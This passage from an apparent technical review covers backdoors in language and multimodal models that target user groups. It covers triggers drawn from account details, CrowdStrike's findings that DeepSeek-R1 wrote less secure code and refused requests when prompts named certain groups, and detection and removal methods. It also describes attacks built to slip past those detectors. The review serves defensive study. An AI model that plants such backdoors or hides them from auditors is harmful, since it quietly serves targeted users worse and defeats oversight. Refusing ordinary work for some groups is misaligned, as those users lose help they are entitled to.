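In a real service, the model usually reads the user's message along with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the operator that the user doesn't normally see. The system prompt may contain the user's name, location or preferred language, and some services also add notes from earlier conversations, known as memory. Any of these could be a trigger linked to a user group, and the service would supply it without the user having to type it.

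| Information | Has anyone tested it as a trigger? |
|---|---|
| Language of the message | Yes, in text models (*BadLingual*) |
| Speaker's voice | Yes, in speech models (Krčo and colleagues) |
| Text from a tool or program | Yes, with a fixed string (Zeng and colleagues) |
| Sign that the model is in use by the public | Yes, with a fixed tag, but it does not identify a user |
| Group named in the system prompt | Only in a model with no known planted backdoor (CrowdStrike, below) |
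| Account name, location or language setting | Apparently not |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Apparently not |

The fixed tag comes from earlier work by Anthropic described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Huang and colleagues suggest using "Siri" or "Alexa" as a key, which would also identify the product instead of the person.

Account details could make a backdoor much more selective than a voice or dialect could, because a service tends to write them in the same words every time and models learn fixed text triggers easily. If a backdoor triggered by an account detail matched the edited Nemotron model's success rate of 99% and false-trigger rate of 0.14%, and 20,000 of 1,000,000 users belonged to the group, members would make up about 94% of the users affected. In the earlier example, with rates of 90% and 1%, they made up 65%. For a group of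 100, members would make up only about 7%, even with the Nemotron rates.

The attacker would have to know how the service writes user details in the model's input. A provider or insider would know, but someone posting poisoned pages on the web years earlier probably would not. The service can also leave out a user's location when the model doesn't need it to answer, which removes that trigger.

Account triggers would be easy to miss in testing, because testers often run a model without the service's system prompt or use accounts that contain their own details. To catch these triggers, a test would have to include realistic account information for each group.

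### Less secure code for some groups

In November 2025, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* described a case that resembles a group-targeted backdoor. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese text model, 50 programming tasks and varied the system prompt by adding irrelevant phrases such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". The researchers ran the downloadable model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

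Without such phrases, 19% of R1's replies contained vulnerable code. Lawfare puts the figure for a Western open model at 16%, so R1's baseline rate was not unusually high. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied.

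The 27.2% figure for Tibet is a rough estimate. CrowdStrike tested each combination of phrases with 250 replies, so the figure represents 68 replies and has a 95% interval of about 22% to 33%. That interval is probably too narrow, because each task appears five times and the AI judge that scored the code was right only 91% of the time in a check against a human. CrowdStrike also tested 121 combinations, so a few would stand out by chance. The broader finding is stronger evidence, because CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

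CrowdStrike does not claim that anyone planted a backdoor, and it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model for one purpose causes bad behavior elsewhere. Training R1 to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

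A disparity like this is weak evidence of a backdoor because biased training text or an unintended side effect of political training could also produce it. The size of the change doesn't settle the question either. Backdoors in many experiments cause a near-total switch, but some deliberately planted ones have effects as small as this eight-point rise. To show that someone planted a backdoor, investigators would need evidence of how it got there, such as poisoned training examples, an unexplained change to the model's parameters or records of the training.

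The refusals are closer to a deliberate rule. In some cases, R1 planned the code in detail in its written reasoning, then gave only a short refusal as its final answer. CrowdStrike had added no outside filter, so it concludes that this behavior must come from the model's parameters. DeepSeek may have trained the model to avoid a banned group, which would be a content policy. Whether an undisclosed policy counts as a backdoor depends on what the developer intended and told users, which can't be determined from the outputs alone.

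The people affected also don't exactly match the named groups. The phrases described an organization or place, so a Uyghur programmer who never mentioned being Uyghur would get ordinary code, while a foreign contractor working for a Uyghur organization might not get it.

### The public record

Attackers target the software around AI models. In October 2026, a compromised release of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, stole users' credentials (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). In November, two releases of Microsoft's own agent framework contained code that stole login tokens, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026). Both incidents involved malicious code in a software package, not a model that had learned a hidden rule. A scanner that looks for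 malicious code could catch this kind of attack but would miss a backdoor in a model's parameters.

The Hacker News reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the edited-neuron method. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed a group-targeted backdoor in a deployed multimodal service.

The lack of confirmed cases offers limited reassurance. In an essay on attacks that secretly alter AI systems, Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage may never become public, because victims don't want to admit it and attackers have no reason to advertise it. With a group-targeted backdoor, the victims may not know that other users get different answers.

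## Finding and removing backdoors aimed at a group

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor aimed at a small group because they include so few of its members. If 1 in 1,000 users belongs to the group, a test of 200 random users has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of including no members. If one member takes part and gets the payload, the tester sees one bad answer in 200, which looks like an ordinary error. Testers need about 3,000 random users for a 95% chance of including even one member, and about 30,000 to expect 30 members.

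### Testing each group separately

A developer can avoid this problem by testing the model on inputs from a fixed number of people in each group, or on imitations of such inputs, and scoring each group separately, so that a group's rarity among users no longer matters. Outsiders can run this test too, since it requires only the model's answers. The number of answers needed depends mostly on the payload.

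| Payload | Answers needed from the group |
|---|---|
| An obvious insult in 90% of answers | 2 |
| An obvious insult in 5% of answers | 59 |
| Errors rise from 19% to 27.2% of answers | About 410, and as many from a comparison group |

The first two figures give at least a 95% chance of seeing the insult. The third gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. The third figure is based on the rates CrowdStrike measured when it told DeepSeek-R1 that the code was for a control system in Tibet.

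Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 50 groups and a 5% threshold, a model that treats everyone alike has about a 92% chance of failing the test for at least one group. A threshold strict enough to prevent this raises the third figure to about 890 answers per group.

The tester also has to decide which groups to test. Combining 20 languages, 10 regions, 5 age bands and 2 sexes gives 2,000 groups, and testing each with 410 answers would take 820,000 answers. Even those tests would not cover a backdoor tied to one person's voice. As with the defenses for image generators, the tester has to think of the right inputs first.

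A group-conditioned backdoor, which also needs an added trigger, passes this kind of audit.

| | Without the added trigger | With the added trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | Normal answer | Payload |
| Everyone else | Normal answer | Normal answer |

An audit by group covers only the first column, so testing 10,000 members reveals no more than testing 10. The tester could search for the trigger, but its effect is hard to detect in mixed inputs. If the group accounts for 2% of the inputs, even the exact trigger changes only about 2% of the answers. *BadFair* evaded two detectors for much the same reason. Searching each group's inputs separately would avoid this dilution, but the tester would have to repeat the search for every group.

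### Three defenses for models that take images

Several defenses look for signs of a backdoor without requiring the tester to guess the group or the trigger. Three recent ones for multimodal models all assume that the trigger is something added to the picture. In their main tests, the researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5 on data in which 10% of the pictures were poisoned, mostly with a small black square in the center. The payload was a fixed sentence.

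Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, clean the training data. Their method, Believe Your Eyes, uses the fact that a backdoored model concentrates its attention on the square when it begins to answer. They measure this concentration by entropy:

$$
H=-\sum_{t}A_t\log A_t
$$

Here *A*<sub>t</sub> is the share of the model's attention to the picture that falls on patch *t*. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 patches, so evenly spread attention has an entropy of about 6.4, while attention to a single patch has an entropy of 0. The method has four steps:

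1. The developer fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, which plants any backdoor that the data contains.
2. The developer runs the model on the same data and calculates the entropy for each example in each layer.
3. The developer selects the layers where the examples form two clearly separate clusters, and averages each example's entropy over those layers.
4. The developer discards the examples with low entropy and repeats the fine-tuning on the rest.

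This method requires no clean examples and no knowledge of the trigger. Across four datasets and both models, it found between 80.3% and 99.8% of the poisoned examples. Its lowest detection rate was with LLaVA on the Flickr30k captions, where it missed about 200 of the 1,000 poisoned pictures, yet the attack succeeded on the new model only 1.4% of the time. This is consistent with *BackdoorVLM*, in which small patches had weak results at low poisoning rates.

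The filter also discards some clean examples. In the main tests, at least 92% of what it removed was poisoned, but the figure fell to 80% when the trigger was a checkerboard patch. If the discarded clean examples came mostly from one group's pictures, the cleaned model could become less accurate for that group. Rong and colleagues did not break their results down by group.

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses the same sign to clean each picture when a user submits it. It finds the patches that receive unusually high attention, then narrows these to the ones in or next to areas that also stand out in the second half of the model's layers, where the trigger's effect is strongest. It sets the vectors for those patches to zero and runs the model again. The service doesn't have to retrain anything, but it needs access to the model's internal vectors.

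Besides avoiding the payload, the second run often gives the right answer. On triggered science questions, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 0.35% to 83.9%, close to the 84.6% it scored on clean questions with the defense running. But the method also removes the most-attended patches from clean pictures, and InternVL's accuracy on clean science questions fell from 97.9% to 90.3%. In a skin photograph, the most-attended patch could be the mole the doctor is asking about, although the tests did not include medical pictures.

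Triggers that blend into the picture were harder to remove. With a logo as the trigger, 5.8% of attacks on LLaVA still succeeded, compared with 0.8% for the black square. Accuracy on clean questions was also lower with the logo.

*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, by Rong, Huang and colleagues, also presented at AAAI in 2026, describes the third defense, Trap on Text. It keeps the picture, replaces every token of the question with a random one, and runs the model again. A normal answer should change and become less certain. If the two answers share a phrase and the model is about equally confident in both, the method flags the input. STRIP, the older defense, instead keeps the question and changes the picture.

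The table compares attack success rates, in percent, before and after each defense. The starting rates differ because each study trained its own backdoored models.

| Model and dataset | Believe Your Eyes | PurMM | Trap on Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 97.3 → 0.1 | 99.6 → 0.8 | 98.7 → 0.0 |
| LLaVA, IconQA | 87.9 → 0.0 | 84.4 → 4.0 | 91.2 → 0.0 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 82.8 → 1.4 | 83.0 → 5.4 | not tested |
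| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.1 → 9.0 | 97.5 → 8.5 | 98.9 → 0.1 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 92.1 → 6.9 | 93.1 → 31.5 | 94.5 → 0.3 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 76.6 → 12.4 | 85.5 → 27.3 | not tested |

Trap on Text had the best results and hardly affected clean accuracy. It stopped nearly every attack that used a faint pattern over the whole image. When only 1% of the data was poisoned, 4.8% of attacks with a square trigger succeeded.

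But the payload made detection easier. Normal answers in these two datasets are short choices from a list, while the payload was a whole sentence refusing to answer, so a repeated phrase is a clear sign of the backdoor. A one-word payload, such as the diagnosis "melanoma", would give the method much less to compare.

The test of a two-part trigger is also weak evidence. The attacker added the word "banana" to the question and a trigger to the picture, but the attack was unreliable even before the defense, with a success rate of 32.0% for the square and 21.8% for the faint pattern. Trap on Text reduced these rates to 4.5% and 0.7%. Replacing every token also removes "banana", so a backdoor that needed both parts should have stopped working on the second question, and the method should have missed it. The method's success suggests that the picture trigger alone was often enough.

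All three defenses would probably also miss a backdoor triggered by the user's language. Believe Your Eyes looks for unusual attention to part of a picture, and there is no obvious reason a German question would cause that. PurMM changes only the picture, so the question stays in German. Trap on Text replaces the German words with random tokens, which removes the trigger from the second question and makes the backdoored model look normal.

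None of the three methods handles audio, and adapting them to a voice trigger would be difficult. A method that looks for a narrow focus of attention might find a click in a recording, but a person's voice runs through the whole recording. Natural objects used as triggers pose a similar problem in pictures, because a clean model should also attend closely to a car when someone asks about it.

### Comparing activations across groups of prompts

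A method for text models comes closer to handling cases where the targeted group is unknown. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares a suspect model with a clean one on 518 sets of ten prompts. The sets cover different topics, requests and things users say about themselves. The method compares the models' activations, the vectors inside a model as it processes a prompt, so the auditor doesn't have to trigger the payload or recognize it.

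Two models normally differ in many harmless ways. To remove most of these differences, the researchers first fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden rule. The score for a new prompt *x* adds up the remaining differences over all the layers:

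$$
s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big[1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big]
$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the activation at layer ℓ for the prompt's last token. The researchers average the score over each group and express the average in standard deviations above the norm. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one of the 518 groups would exceed 3 by chance.

Two of their test backdoors target users based on what they say about themselves. One makes the model respond romantically to people who reveal acute distress. The other makes it give answers that favor redistributing wealth, but only if the user claims a federal affiliation, such as working for the Department of Justice, and asks about policy. The table lists the groups the researchers highlight for each backdoor.

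| Backdoor | Group of prompts | Standard deviations above the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic replies | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Romantic replies | Serious diagnosis in the family | 6.4 |
| Romantic replies | Financial crisis | 4.0 |
| Political slant | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Political slant | Claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |
| Political slant | Question that assumes certain political views | 2.8 |

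Testing a group by itself can miss the federal backdoor, because it requires both a federal employee and a question about schools. A federal employee who asks for a recipe gets a normal answer, and so does anyone else who asks about schools. The activations still differed for each condition alone, but an auditor would have to work out that the two belong together. Testing every pair among the top 5% of groups (26 groups) would take 325 combinations, compared with 133,903 for all 518. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0, so the right combination should stand out.

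But the clue about the user's job was imprecise. A civil rights lawyer need not work for the government, and elsewhere Haselhorst and colleagues instead name "claiming a federal position" as a high-scoring group. They also chose a few of the groups because those groups were close to a trigger. An auditor who included no prompts about jobs could miss that half of the condition.

The method worked less well when the clean model came from a different family. In that case, none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores for the romantic backdoor was related to the trigger. The method also cannot find a meaningless trigger, such as a random string, unless the auditor's prompts happen to contain it.

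An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with a backdoor that responds to an obsession with Harry Potter, and concluded that hiding the backdoor means losing the behavior. But in one setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the telltale group fell from first to 31st, just outside the top 5%. The false-trigger rate rose to 8%, which an attacker who values secrecy might accept.

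All the suspects were text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A language trigger, such as German, could also violate the method's main assumption. If the ordinary prompts include German, the clean model will learn to copy whatever the suspect does in German, and the difference between them will disappear. Leaving German out of those prompts would avoid that, but then harmless differences in how the models handle German could also raise the score.

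In one test of Qwen2.5, a released model with no known planted backdoor, prompts about politically sensitive topics in China scored higher than any other group. A similar comparison for Llama 2 showed no such peak. As with CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek, the Qwen2.5 result doesn't establish intent.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method, published in November 2026, compares the model's weights with those of a trusted model to find the token in the vocabulary that the differences affect most. It also applies only to text models.

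If Δ*W* is the change in one set of weights and *x*<sub>k</sub> is the vector that normally represents token *k* at that point in the model, then the size of Δ*W x*<sub>k</sub> measures how much the model's response to that token has changed. This number is of little use by itself, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Even two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its usual result in clean models:

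$$
z_k=\frac{\lVert \Delta W\,x_k\rVert-\mu_k}{s_k}
$$

Here μ<sub>k</sub> and *s*<sub>k</sub> are the mean and standard deviation for token *k* over pairs of clean models. About five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model are enough. The method reports the token with the highest score in any of the early layers it examines.

That token belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token was "ledger". An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, which is far easier than guessing all of it. The models had at most about half a billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much larger models that services use.

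This approach suits a group trigger made of fixed words, such as a location that a service adds to every prompt. But it ignores tokens shorter than three letters, so it would miss a two-letter country code. It is less suited to a language trigger, which involves thousands of tokens, or to a voice trigger, which corresponds to no token in the vocabulary.

Khilar also built an attack that defeats the method. The attacker adds the detector's measurement to the training loss, which penalizes changes that would reveal the trigger. The method then failed on both triggers tested at every penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked 100% of the time and clean accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first at some individual points in the model, so a longer list of candidates might recover it, perhaps with more false alarms.

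Finding the trigger this way does not show which weights to repair. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the changes that reveal the trigger are not the only ones that make it work.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

Once a developer knows the trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) insert the trigger into 1% of ordinary training texts and leave the rest of each text unchanged. These examples work like the negative samples in an attack. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the chosen backdoor.

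The researchers had planted up to eight backdoors in each of six text models, with different three-word phrases as triggers. Removing one backdoor sometimes weakened others. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the trigger for German output also suppressed the one for French, and so did unlearning the triggers for upper-case or lower-case text. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

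Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant some backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's as well. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes a related method that plants test backdoors to find the parts of a model that several triggers share, then suppresses those parts. Two other methods in the report cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to about 10% or less in most tests. One removes suspicious directions from an adapter's parameters, and the other confines the backdoor to a separate block during training and then switches the block off.

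A developer who doesn't know the trigger often just trains the model further on clean data, with mixed results. This had no effect in Bouger and colleagues' comparison runs. In earlier experiments, it almost eliminated the football trigger from the driving model but left most of the backdoor in the poisoned connector.

How well training on clean data removes a backdoor depends partly on whether that data contains the trigger. The training reduces the loss only on clean inputs, so if the trigger never appears in them, nothing directly teaches the model to respond to it normally. The backdoor then weakens only if the training happens to change the parameters it depends on. Twenty steps may change those parameters very little, while longer training on a different kind of picture may change them a lot.

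This gives defenders an advantage against group-linked triggers. A developer cannot add an unknown patch to the clean data, but they can add correctly answered examples from many languages, accents and kinds of user. The examples from the group that the attacker chose will contain the trigger. Voice backdoors fit this explanation, since only clean data that included the target's own speech removed them from every model tested. The approach is more practical for languages than for individual voices, because a developer can list the main languages of a service's users.

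Backdoors designed to survive retraining, such as PFBA and the robot backdoor in *Inject Once Survive Later*, should last longer than those planted by just adding poisoned examples. The developer's training method can also strengthen a backdoor, as replaying old data did with PFBA.

The type of payload is a less reliable guide to how hard a backdoor is to remove. Fixed sentences were the hardest payloads to remove in Bouger and colleagues' experiments, but in Fortier and colleagues' speech model and in *BadToken*, they were easier to remove than subtler payloads. These studies used different models, triggers and amounts of training, so the payload may not have caused the difference.

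A lower average success rate after retraining doesn't guarantee that the targeted group is safe. If a backdoor's success rate falls from 90% to 5% across all triggered inputs, but the group supplies only 5% of those inputs, the backdoor could still work on all of that group's inputs. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for each group after the repair, using the trigger if they know it.
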